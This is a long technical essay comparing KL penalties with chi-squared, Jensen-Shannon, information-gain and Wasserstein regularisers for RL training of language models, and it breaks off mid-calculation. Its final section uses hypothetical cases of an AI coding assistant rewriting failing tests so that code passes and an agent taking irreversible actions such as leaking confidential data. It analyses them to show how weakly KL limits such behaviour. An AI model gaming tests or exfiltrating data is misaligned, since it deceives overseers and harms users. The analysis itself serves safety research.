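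Wu and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on fresh replies need not be much slower when another divergence replaces KL. They give an algorithm whose regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds of feedback, grows only with the logarithm of T for every divergence that meets their conditions. The choice of divergence affects the constant factor. Their proof assumes that the true reward function is in a finite list of candidates. Each divergence also has its own best policy, so low regret means that training reaches that policy efficiently, even if the policy is not a good one.

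Chi-squared divergence does not add up over tokens as KL does, and this is harder to work around. Suppose that each of 500 tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, independently of the others. KL is then about 0.005 per token and 2.5 for the whole reply. For chi-squared, one plus the divergence multiplies across tokens, so the whole reply has a divergence of 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. Most of that figure comes from a few replies with enormous probability ratios, and an ordinary batch of samples would probably contain none of them. A developer can penalise each token's chi-squared separately, but that is a different objective, and the formula for the best policy over whole replies no longer applies.

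## Information gain as a measure of policy change

Statisticians often call KL divergence the information gain from one distribution to another, so a proposal to replace KL with information gain must specify what the information is about. It could be about which of two policies produced an output, which weights a network should have, or how one text differs from another. The first of these has two different measures, so there are four readings in all.

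A small example helps compare these measures. A model completes a sentence with one of four words, and two training runs change its policy in different ways.

| Word | Reference policy | "Kitten" policy | "Table" policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| kitten | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| dog | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| table | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Both new policies have a KL divergence of 3.54 nats from the reference (in either direction), a total variation of 0.92 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.82 bits, though most people would call the change to "kitten" the smaller one.

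### Evidence about which policy wrote an output

Suppose a judge knows all these probabilities and sees one word, which came from either the reference policy or the kitten policy. The word "kitten" is 47 times as likely under the kitten policy, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that policy by 47. "Cat" divides them by 47, and "dog" or "table" leaves them where they were. The logarithm of this factor measures the strength of the evidence. Its average over words from the kitten policy is

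$$0.94\ln 47-0.02\ln 47=3.54\ \text{nats}$$

which is the KL divergence. This was its original purpose: according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, Kullback and Leibler introduced it for the statistical problem of discrimination, which means working out which population a sample came from.

Evidence adds across independent outputs. When the yes-or-no assistant's share of "no" answers rises from 50% to 51%, each answer provides 0.0002 nats of evidence on average, so a judge would need about 15,000 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1.

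This view also gives KL's asymmetry a meaning. When "no" rises from 1% to 50%, an observer needs fewer answers to identify the new policy as their source than to identify the old one. But this is only an interpretation of KL, and a developer who adopted it would keep using the same penalty.

### A coin toss between two policies

Suppose a fair coin decides which policy writes the word, so the judge starts with exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. If the word is "kitten", the probability that the kitten policy wrote it is 0.94/0.96, or 98%, which leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty. "Cat" leaves the same amount, and "dog" or "table" leaves the full bit. The word is "cat" or "kitten" 96% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.18 bits, and seeing the word removes 0.82 bits on average.

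The average reduction in the judge's uncertainty is the mutual information between the output and the coin. If P and Q are the two policies and M is their average, seeing an output y multiplies the judge's probability for P by P(y)/M(y), from ½ to P(y)/(2M(y)). The average logarithm of this factor over outputs from P is the KL divergence of P from M, and the same holds for Q. The mutual information is the mean of these two divergences, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure fits the phrase "information gain" best because it is an expected reduction in uncertainty about a stated question. Its maximum is 1 bit, the entropy of a fair coin.

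The upper limit of 1 bit is a drawback for long replies. For ten words drawn independently from the kitten policy, the KL divergence from the reference is 35 nats, and for twenty it is 71, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is within 0.0001 of 1 bit in both cases. Once a judge can nearly always tell which model wrote a reply, a Jensen–Shannon penalty on whole replies hardly grows as the policy moves further from the reference.

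### Beliefs about the weights

In Bayesian statistics, learning changes a probability distribution over possible weights. The information gained about the weights is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after learning. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, so the developer has to assume a distribution to calculate this.

The simplest assumption is a bell curve centred on the current weights, with the same spread σ in every direction. If an update moves the weights by δ, the information gain is |δ|²/(2σ²), which is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance and has the same problems. With σ = 1, the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the ReLU example has an information gain of about 41 nats, although no output changes.

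A better assumption makes the distribution narrow in directions that affect the outputs strongly and wide in the others. If its precision matches what n outputs would reveal about the weights, the information gain is

$$\frac n2\,\delta^TF\delta\;\approx\;n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where F is the Fisher matrix and the KL on the right is the ordinary one between the two policies' outputs. For small steps, then, this version is KL multiplied by a constant. For large steps it has the weakness of elastic weight consolidation, because the sensitivities in F go out of date as the weights move.

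### Description length and compression

Information can also mean the length of a message. An efficient code gives common words short codewords, so in a code designed for the reference policy, "cat" takes 0.09 bits on average and "kitten" takes 5.64. *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* describes KL as the expected extra length per item from using a code built for the wrong distribution. Words from the kitten policy average 5.53 bits in the reference policy's code and 0.42 in their own. The difference of 5.11 bits, or 3.54 nats, is the KL divergence of the kitten policy from the reference policy, so measuring a policy change by description length gives KL again.

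Applied to individual texts, it gives something new. The information distance between two texts is roughly the length of the shortest program that turns either one into the other. No algorithm can compute this in general, but a file compressor gives an approximation, the normalised compression distance:

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\big(C(x),C(y)\big)}{\max\big(C(x),C(y)\big)}$$

Here C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined. If the texts compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,500 together, the distance is 500/1,200, or 0.42. The distance is near 0 for identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones.

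Unlike KL, this distance depends on what the outputs contain. But an ordinary compressor mostly detects repeated strings of characters, so, like a count of shared words, it would probably put painkiller reply A closer to the dangerous reply C than to the harmless reply B. That is worse than treating B and C alike. Using a language model as the compressor might work better.

The distance also compares two texts rather than two policies. Its average over random pairs of replies would not be zero even for identical policies, because two replies from the same policy usually differ. A developer would need to subtract that baseline or match the replies in some way.

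### The relabelling argument

The four-word example suggests a general argument against using evidence about which policy wrote a text to measure changes in meaning. If every word is replaced with a code number, using the same code for both policies, a judge who knows the code can tell the policies apart exactly as well as before. Swapping the labels "kitten" and "table" is a relabeling of the same kind. It leaves the reference policy unchanged, because that policy gives both words a probability of 0.02, but it turns the kitten policy into the table policy. Any measure of how easily a judge can tell two policies apart must therefore give the same value to a change from the reference policy to either one, so it cannot reflect that a kitten is more like a cat than a table is.

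The mathematical premise is sound because relabelling only reorders the terms in the sum that defines an f-divergence, which leaves its value unchanged. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves the same invariance for continuous outputs under smooth, invertible transformations, and *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) extends it to more general spaces.

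*Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) goes further and states that f-divergences are the only divergences with this invariance. That claim needs some qualification, because the square of KL also has it, and so does the ordinary L2 distance between the two lists of probabilities when the list of words is finite. The argument therefore rules out not just the f-divergences but any formula that uses only the probabilities.

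The premise that the judge knows every probability and never misreads a word is easier to question. Suppose a reader confuses "cat" and "kitten" 30% of the time, in both directions. The KL between what this reader perceives under the reference policy and under the kitten policy is only 0.30 nats, compared with 3.50 for the table policy. Swapping "kitten" and "table" now changes the result, because the reader confuses "cat" with "kitten" but not with "table". The reader's error rates add information about similarity that the probabilities lack, but someone has to specify them.

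The argument also assumes that a regulariser should treat the two changes differently. That seems right for limiting total drift, but it is wrong for a single step. "Kitten" is as rare as "table" among the reference policy's samples, and similarity in meaning does not make the estimated reward any more reliable, so a trust region needs a measure that ignores meaning.

### Information about a chosen variable

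One can measure information gain on a variable that matters, such as the meaning of the outputs, instead of on their exact words. If "cat" and "kitten" count as one category, the reference policy and the kitten policy both give that category a probability of 0.96, and the KL between them is zero. The table policy still differs from the reference, with a KL of 3.49 nats and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.79 bits.

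I think this reply succeeds against the argument as stated, because the categories break the symmetry between "kitten" and "table".

 The painkiller example shows what the choice of variable does to KL. Sort the replies by dose, so that A and B count as the same. KL then splits exactly into a part for the dose and a part for the wording among replies with the same dose:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{dose}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{dose}})+\sum_{d}P(d)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid d)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid d)\big)$$

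| Part of the reverse KL, in nats | Run X (new wording) | Run Y (triple dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dose | 0 | 2.38 |
| Change in wording at the same dose | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.46 | 2.46 |

A developer could penalise the first part heavily and the second lightly or not at all. The part for the dose can never exceed the total because of the data-processing inequality. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states this rule as the fact that processing two distributions in the same way can only lose information about the difference between them. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) states that nothing is lost if the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the chosen variable. Run Y nearly meets this condition. The 0.08 nats arise because the run cut A's probability to an eighteenth but left B's unchanged.

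Categories are all-or-nothing, so a policy that mostly said "dog" would score 3.49 nats, the same as the table policy. Wasserstein distances avoid this by assigning a distance to each pair of outputs. The score also excludes changes within a category, even when they matter, as they would for the hurried reader who misunderstands reply B.

This divergence is also harder to estimate than ordinary KL. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that expresses it, and nobody can list all of those replies for a long answer. A developer could sample replies and sort them by meaning. But a meaning with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of being absent from 20 samples of the old policy, and if it appears among the new policy's replies, the estimated reverse KL is infinite. Jensen–Shannon remains finite, which is a practical reason to prefer it here. MAUVE, a measure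 of the gap between generated and human-written text, takes a similar approach. It groups texts by a language model's internal representation of them and computes KL divergences between the group frequencies, though it is meant to evaluate text, not to limit training.

### Policy search with bounded information loss

Some researchers have limited policy updates by an explicit amount of information, measured as KL divergence. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) worried that a learner that jumps to the best action seen so far discards what it knows about the alternatives. One of their test problems is a chain of five states with two actions. The first action gives a reward of 2 and returns the learner to the start, while the second earns nothing until the last state, where it gives a reward of 10. A learner that has seen only the smaller reward may give up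 on the second action too early.

Their method, REPS, maximises expected reward subject to

$$\sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\le\varepsilon$$

where q(s, a) is how often situation s and action a occurred together in the data, and p(s, a) is how often they would under the new policy. This is a reverse KL, but on situations and actions together, so it also counts changes in which situations the policy reaches.

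Averaged over 150 runs on each of three toy problems, REPS did better than ordinary and natural policy gradients. It also learned faster than SARSA, an older algorithm, on a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In simulated table tennis, where it chose among ready-made strokes, the results depended heavily on the starting policy. Starting from a success rate of about 24%, it could converge too early at about 39%, so the limit on information loss evidently did not prevent premature convergence. A better starting policy allowed it to reach 59%. The competing algorithms also differed from REPS in more than their measure of change, so these results are only weak evidence about KL in particular. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2011) followed with model-based and model-free versions and further tests in robotics.

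Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, varied the measure of policy change by using α-divergences, where α = 0 gives forward KL, α = 1 gives reverse KL and α = 2 gives chi-squared. They label the two directions of KL the other way round. With strongly negative α, the policy puts most of its probability on the option that looks best and spreads the rest evenly. With large positive α, it eliminates the worst options and treats the others alike.

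On a problem with 20 options and noisy rewards, extreme values of α generally did worse. On small grid worlds, the most reliable values were between 0 and 1, and on one of them the midpoint, called the Hellinger distance, beat both directions of KL. Values above 1 gave erratic learning, because one underestimate could cut a good action's probability to zero and the policy could never recover it. The painkiller example does not show this drawback of chi-squared, because the reward of every reply there is known in advance. All these measures are f-divergences, however, so the relabelling argument applies to them all.

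### KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update

Ordinary KL-penalised training also involves information gain, in a sense. The formula for its optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that the training approximates this update. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes the KL in the penalty from the KL that measures how far the policy still is from the updated belief. At the optimum, the KL in the penalty is the information gained from the reward, which was 0.28 nats in the painkiller example at β = 1.

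Reverse KL has an advantage over the other f-divergences. If a developer trains on one reward and then on a second, using the first result as the new reference, the final optimum is the same as if they had trained on the sum of the two rewards. The order of the rewards therefore doesn't matter, just as the order of evidence doesn't matter in Bayesian updating. Chi-squared divergence lacks this property.

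The Bayesian reading offers less help with choosing β. Halving β has the same effect as receiving the same evidence twice, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much evidence a reward of 1 represents. The Bayesian reading also doesn't protect against a flawed reward model, because the model's errors count as evidence too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the equivalence but adds that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL. It cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased proxy reward (the measured reward used in training) at the same KL but did not increase true reward.

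### Proposals to use information gain directly

Reinforcement learning researchers who use the term "information gain" mostly treat it as something to increase. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) rewards an agent for exploring where it expects to learn most. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* trains language-model agents that search for answers over several turns, and rewards each turn based on how the model's beliefs change. Neither paper uses information gain to limit how far the policy moves.

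*Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) limits the mutual information between situations and actions, and relates this limit to a KL penalty whose reference is the policy's own average behaviour across situations. Mutual information measures how much the policy's actions depend on the situation, not how much the policy has changed. For example, if an assistant answers "yes" to half of its prompts and "no" to the other half, and the prompt fully determines the answer, the mutual information is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if training reversed every answer. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) keeps the KL penalty and restricts the information the reference policy receives.

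No published method appears to replace the KL penalty with information gain by name. f-DPO comes closest to testing this. In that work, Wang and colleagues kept a language model near its reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is in effect the information about the coin. Their results come from preference pairs, so they do not show how the measure would perform as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They also do not test information about meaning, because f-DPO compares the probabilities of whole replies without sorting them into categories.

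## Wasserstein distances that take account of meaning

A Wasserstein distance requires a distance between every pair of outputs, so two replies can be more or less alike instead of simply the same or different. It measures the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one policy's output distribution into the other's.

### Moving probability at a cost

A coupling is a plan for the move. It is a table whose entry γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that goes from output y under the old policy Q to output x under the new policy P, so its rows add up to P and its columns to Q. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

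$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y)$$

In the four-word example, the optimal plan for the kitten policy moves 0.92 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten" and leaves the rest where it is. Suppose the distance from "cat" is 0.2 to "kitten" and 1.0 to "table", and no detour through a third word is shorter. The kitten policy is then 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.184 from the reference, and the table policy is 0.92 × 1.0 = 0.92 from it.

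The relabelling argument does not apply to this distance, because it assigns different costs to "kitten" and "table". Those costs are the only reason the two policies have different Wasserstein distances. If every pair of different words had a cost of 1, the Wasserstein distance would equal total variation, which is 0.92 for both policies.

The cost table alone therefore determines how similar two replies count as being. For the painkiller replies, suppose a developer sets a cost of 0.1 between A and B, which give the same dose, and 1 between either of them and C. The distance is then 0.085 for the harmless run X and 0.85 for run Y, which tripled the dose. Another developer might set the cost to the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one reply into the other. That takes five edits from A to B and one from A to C, so run X scores 4.25 and run Y scores 0.85.

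Several of the methods below rely on a second way to calculate the same number. It assigns each output a value φ, such that no two values differ by more than the distance between their outputs. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in average value between the two policies that any such assignment can produce, provided the distance between outputs is a metric. For the kitten policy, a value of 0.2 on "kitten" and 0 on "cat" gives 0.2 × (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.184 again. These values, known as dual variables, turn a distance between policies into a penalty on individual outputs.

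### The best policy under a Wasserstein penalty

In *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, Song, He and colleagues (2023) derived the policy that maximises reward minus β times the Wasserstein distance from the old policy. This policy moves all of each output's old probability to whichever output has the highest reward after subtracting β times the transport cost. The table applies this rule to the painkiller replies, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and transport costs based on dose.

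| Penalty strength β | A: every six hours | B: four times a day | C: every two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Between 1.11 and 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Between 1 and 1.11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With meaning-based transport costs, the policy can adopt the harmless rewording completely over a wide range of β while the dangerous reply stays at its original 5%. A KL penalty cannot do this, because under KL the two replies differ only in their rewards. With transport costs based on word edits, no value of β produces this result, and the dangerous reply takes over once β falls below 2.

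Even with good transport costs, the protection ends abruptly as β falls. The dangerous reply has a probability of 0.05 at β = 1.12 and 0.95 at β = 1.10. Total variation had the same fault when used as a reference penalty. The penalty for adopting an output also doesn't depend on how rare it was under the reference policy. A reply that the reference policy gave once in a million times is penalized no more than an equally distant one that it gave 5% of the time. Reverse KL penalizes the first much more heavily, which is one reason to use it.

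### Sinkhorn distances

Finding the cheapest plan is a linear program, and Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, describes its cost as prohibitive once there are more than a few hundred outputs. He proposed adding a term that favours spread-out plans:

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{x,y}\gamma(x,y)\,c(x,y)-\frac1\lambda H(\gamma)$$

where H is the entropy of the plan, a measure of how evenly it spreads the probability. A large λ means little smoothing. The solution now has a simple form, and one can find it by repeated rescaling. Start with a table K whose entries are e^(−λc), so that cheap moves have entries near 1 and expensive ones have entries near 0. Multiply each row by a factor u that makes the row add up to the new policy's probability for that output. Then multiply each column by a factor v that does the same for the old policy. Fixing the columns upsets the rows, so the algorithm goes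 back and forth until both are nearly right. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes the procedure in the same way, as renormalising the rows and columns in turn. Cuturi reports that it is several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary solvers.

Smoothing makes the transport plan move probability between words even when the two policies are identical. For example, if both policies answer "cat" and "kitten" equally often and the cost between the words is 0.2, the smoothed plan with λ = 10 moves 12% of the probability from one word to the other. A penalty on this distance therefore pulls the trained policy towards a slightly blurred version of the reference. With λ = 100, the blurring in this example is negligible.

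### Comparing whole trajectories

Some reinforcement learning methods use these distances to compare whole episodes instead of single actions. Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, point out that if three policies each always follow a different path, KL and total variation rate every pair as equally different, even if two of the paths nearly coincide. Their method maps each trajectory (the full sequence of situations, actions and rewards) to a point, such as the share of time it spends in each cell of a grid. It then measures the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these points and a fixed distribution.

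The training algorithm learns the dual potentials φ alongside the policy and adds them to the reward with a positive or negative sign. The sign determines whether the policy is drawn towards the fixed distribution or pushed away from it. Drawing it closer can, for example, help reuse a good route over hilly ground for a different type of vehicle, while pushing it away could give a telecommunications network a backup policy that doesn't depend on the same links.

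*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder et al., 2019) applies the same idea to policy updates. Its behaviour-guided policy gradient replaces TRPO's KL limit with a penalty on the smoothed Wasserstein distance from the previous policy. The dual form of this distance assigns high scores to behaviour that is common under one policy and rare under the other, so the scores show which behaviour accounts for the distance.

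The method did better than KL-based TRPO on all six simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. But the point representing each trajectory was just its list of actions, which TRPO also compares. The gain is therefore evidence for using Wasserstein distances between actions, not for using a richer description of behaviour. Pacchiano and colleagues also prove an improvement bound like TRPO's, but the bound is for a map that counts visits to each situation, and these experiments did not use that map.

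### Wasserstein steps and trust regions

The natural gradient uses the Fisher matrix, which describes how fast KL grows as the weights move. *Efficient Wasserstein Natural Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a matrix that describes how fast a Wasserstein distance between behaviours grows. Steps then go further in directions where behaviour changes little by that distance. To avoid building a matrix with a row for every weight, the method describes the change in behaviour with a limited set of M functions and solves a system of M equations. Like the Fisher matrix, the Wasserstein matrix is an approximation for short steps.

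Song and colleagues instead limit the Wasserstein distance itself, using the rule behind the table above. They call the exact version WPO and the smoothed version SPO. In their motivating example, an agent on a row of seven squares can move left, move right or pick up an object. The distance between left and right is 1, and the distance between picking up and either move is 4. With a limit of 1 per update, the Wasserstein version could change "left" to "right" in several squares at once, while the KL version could change only one. The Wasserstein version therefore found the best policy sooner.

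On Taxi, a standard test in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger, a policy trained with WPO succeeded 75% of the time, while one trained with TRPO ran out of time in every episode. TRPO is therefore a weak baseline on this test. On another test, Chain, the methods were about equal, and PPO did best on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm. On four simulated robots, WPO and SPO did better on average over ten runs than both the behaviour-guided method and the Wasserstein natural gradient. SPO usually learned faster than WPO but ended with a somewhat lower reward.

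A more controlled comparison changed only the distance. On Chain, KL was slightly better when the algorithm estimated how good each action was from 1,000 samples, and Wasserstein was better with 100 or 250. Song and colleagues explain that the Wasserstein rule moves probability from one action to another only when the estimated gain exceeds β times the distance between the two actions, so small gains that may be noise don't change the policy. That is plausible, but total variation would also impose such a threshold, with the same distance for every pair of actions, so the result may have nothing to do with similarity.

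They also prove that each WPO update improves the policy if the estimates of the actions' advantages are exact. The proof holds for any β, including zero, which means no limit, so the guarantee comes from knowing which actions are better and not from staying close to the old policy. If the estimates are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), the same amount as for KL-based methods. These experiments therefore do little to answer the earlier objection to using meaning in a trust region, that similarity does not make a rare token's estimated reward any more reliable. The case for using meaning to limit total drift is stronger.

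### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to total drift in language models in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, which is also the source of the four-word example. Their method, WPR, keeps the usual training procedure, in which PPO maximises a reward model's score minus a penalty, but replaces the KL penalty on each token with one based on a Wasserstein distance.

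The cost between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference policy. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at a network's input, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings stay frozen, so the software can calculate the table K once before training, with λ = 100.

At every position in a sampled reply, both policies give a distribution over the next token. The Sinkhorn iterations find the factors u and v for these two distributions, and the price of token i is

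$$\phi_i=\frac1\lambda\log u_i$$

The software then subtracts from the reward β times the rate at which the distance grows as the sampled token's probability rises. The paper prints a minus sign in front of the logarithm, which contradicts its own definition of u. In the four-word example without smoothing, this rate would be 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat", and 1.0 higher for "table" than for "cat". With a KL penalty, the increase would be 7.7 in either case, the difference between log 47 and −log 47.

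Na and colleagues treat the rest of the distance as a constant that training can ignore. This is correct for the token being penalized, but the remaining terms depend on the reply so far, so dropping them misstates how much an early token adds to the drift at later positions. Tang and Munos found a related mistake in KL penalties that treat each token separately.

A full cost table for 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries, so WPR keeps only the 512 nearest neighbours of each token and gives every other move an infinite cost. At each position, it also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the sampled token, and groups the rest into a single dummy token. The rescaling then involves at most 258 tokens, including the dummy.

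With these shortcuts, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48, an increase of 2.5%. Peak memory on one graphics processor rose more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly because it had to hold the cost table.

### How WPR performed

The main tests used Gemma-2B, an open model with about two billion weights, to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answer users in dialogues (HH-RLHF). Training with each penalty started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model. Na and colleagues searched for the best β for each penalty separately. To compare two models, they drew 50 prompts at random and had GPT-4 choose between the models' replies, shown in random order. They repeated this five times.

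The first two columns of results show how often GPT-4 preferred each method to reverse KL. The last column gives MT-Bench scores for the models trained on dialogues. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer on its own.

| Penalty | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein (WPR) | 0.608 | 0.616 | 4.27 |
| Chi-squared | 0.540 | 0.344 | 4.14 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.304 | 0.524 | 4.26 |
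| Jensen–Shannon | 0.204 | 0.424 | 4.20 |
| Total variation | 0.052 | 0.376 | 4.07 |
| Forward KL | 0.040 | 0.564 | 4.25 |
| Reverse KL | – | – | 4.00 |

With 250 comparisons, chance would move a result by about 3 percentage points either way, so GPT-4's preference for these two WPR models over the reverse KL ones is probably real. But the repeats tested the same models on new prompts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

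WPR's advantage was smaller in other experiments. On TL;DR with Gemma-7B, GPT-4 preferred WPR to reverse KL in 53.2% of comparisons, close to an even split, and the paper gives no error bars for this result. On dialogues with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, WPR was preferred in 56.0% of comparisons.

One test used programming problems, so it did not need a model as judge. CodeGemma-7B solved 7.84% of 5,000 problems on its first attempt before reinforcement learning, 8.32% after training with reverse KL, and 8.79% after training with WPR. WPR did better at all three difficulty levels, but its overall gain over reverse KL was only about two dozen problems.

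I would give little weight to the results for the other f-divergences in the table, because the formula for their penalties appears to give the wrong gradient. The penalty on each sampled token is f(u)/u, where u is the token's new probability divided by its reference probability. For reverse KL this is log u, which works. For the others, ordinary reward training ignores how changing the policy changes the penalty itself. Suppose a token has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. A forward KL penalty should push it back up, but this formula penalizes it by 10 × ln 10, or about 23, which pushes it down further. The total-variation formula has the same fault. Forward KL and total variation were the two worst methods on TL;DR, but unless the software corrects for this fault, their scores reflect the implementation rather than the divergences.

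### Does the gain come from meaning?

The WPR and reverse KL penalties mostly rose and fell together during training on TL;DR, with a correlation of 0.917. After rescaling, the WPR penalty rose 0.58 times as fast as the KL penalty, so it was generally weaker. Na and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal drift, by KL or any other measure, so some of WPR's gain could come from allowing the policy to move further.

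One test of whether the penalties reflect meaning used BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are from a language model's internal representations. On summaries, similarity between the old and new models' replies correlated with a lower Wasserstein penalty at 0.22 and with a lower KL penalty at 0.17. On dialogues, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02. The Wasserstein penalty tracked similarity better on both tasks, but even its stronger correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity.

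In a case study, the model answered a question about the largest fair in Massachusetts. Early in the reply, probability switched between closely related tokens, and the KL penalty was large while the WPR penalty was small. The WPR penalty was larger when probability shifted towards unrelated tokens. This is how the method should work, but the case study covers only one reply.

The ablations, which changed one setting at a time, had mixed results. The results are win rates against reverse KL on TL;DR, where the standard settings scored 0.608.

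| Change to WPR | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance between embeddings instead of Euclidean | 0.644 |
| 256 neighbours per token instead of 512 | 0.572 |
| 64 likely tokens per policy instead of 128 | 0.528 |
| 256 likely tokens per policy | 0.584 |
| λ = 10 instead of 100 | 0.552 |
| λ = 200 | 0.612 |
| 5 Sinkhorn iterations instead of 10 | 0.328 |
| 30 Sinkhorn iterations | 0.536 |
| Embeddings from Gemma-7B | 0.556 |

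Na and colleagues attribute the poor result with five iterations to the rescaling not having converged. That doesn't explain why thirty iterations, which give a more exact distance, also produced a worse model than ten. Keeping more tokens or taking embeddings from a larger model made the results worse too. The number of iterations also affects the size of the penalty, so a β that suits ten iterations may not suit five or thirty. Searching for β separately at each setting would make these results easier to interpret.

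They also tried learning the dual potentials with a separate critic network instead of calculating them by Sinkhorn rescaling. They report in a footnote, without figures, that this restrained the policy too little and gave worse results. A critic has to learn potentials for every prompt and partial reply while the policy keeps changing, whereas the Sinkhorn method calculates them afresh at each position.

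### Meaning that builds up over a sentence

WPR compares next tokens, but the meaning of a reply depends on how its tokens combine. Suppose the reference model outputs "It is safe to take both" and the trained model outputs "It is not safe to take both". The policies differ after "is", where the penalty is the distance between the embeddings of "safe" and "not". That distance is the same whatever the sentence is about. After "not", both policies may well continue with "safe to take both", in which case WPR measures no further difference.

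The painkiller replies show how this can reverse the ranking of two changes. Treat each word as one token. Run X replaced A with B, which starts differently, so it moved 0.85 of the probability from "Take" to "One" at the first position. Run Y left the first word alone but changed "six" to "two" in nearly all the replies that reach that point, which also comes to 0.85 on average. Adding up the costs at every position, WPR without smoothing would charge less for the tripled dose than for the harmless rewording, unless the embeddings of "six" and "two" were at least 6% further apart than those of "Take" and "One". Numbers occur in much the same contexts, so they probably aren't. (Whether embeddings are a sound yardstick at all is a question for a later section.)

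The trajectory methods of Abdullah, Pacchiano and their colleagues avoid this problem in principle, because they compare complete episodes. A version for text would have to work from samples, and it would need a measure of how much two whole replies differ, for example from a model that judges whether they give the same advice.

Sampling also adds error. If an assistant answers "yes" and "no" equally often, and the distance between the two answers is 1, two batches of 20 answers from this same policy will differ by 0.125 on average, although the true distance is zero. The error is worse for long replies, because hardly any two are identical and so even the best matching between batches leaves a positive distance. Before using a distance between whole replies as a penalty, a developer would have to estimate the average error and subtract it, or use enough samples to make it small.

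## Distances between outcomes and the protection of true reward

Even a Wasserstein distance between whole replies compares only text, not the outcomes that follow once the model has acted. Changes in a policy's behaviour that look negligible at each step can alter those outcomes a great deal.

### Limiting actions and limiting outcomes

The LessWrong question about KL from the first section begins with an imaginary device called an outcome pump, which makes a chosen outcome more likely by any available route. Someone uses it to get their trapped mother out of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body clear.

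The questioner thinks that failures of this kind were common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s and are uncommon in language models. One possible reason is that modern algorithms limit how far an update may change the probabilities of actions. If training has rewarded carrying people out through the front door, a policy that stays near its old probabilities will rarely blow up the building, even when an explosion would earn a high reward, unless it has already succeeded with similar methods. The questioner adds that such failures can still happen, and that a limit on actions only approximates the limit on outcomes that people want.

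A calculation supports the reply, mentioned in the first section, that a KL penalty restrains wording more than plans. Suppose a coding assistant reaches a point where it can either repair a program or rewrite the test that the program fails. The reference policy rewrites the test 1% of the time, and the trained policy always does. That change adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, and the rest of the response need not add any more, because the trained policy can continue just as the reference policy would after the same choice. Over a response of 5,000 tokens, the average is less than 0.001 nats per token.

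The problem gets worse when a policy has many chances to do harm. Suppose an agent works on a task of 1,000 steps, and each step carries a small risk that it takes some irreversible action, such as sending out confidential data. Training raises the risk from 0.0001 to 0.005 per step. The reverse KL at each step is

$$0.005\ln\frac{0.005}{0.0001}+0.995\ln\frac{0.995}{0.9999}\approx 0.015\ \text{nats}$$

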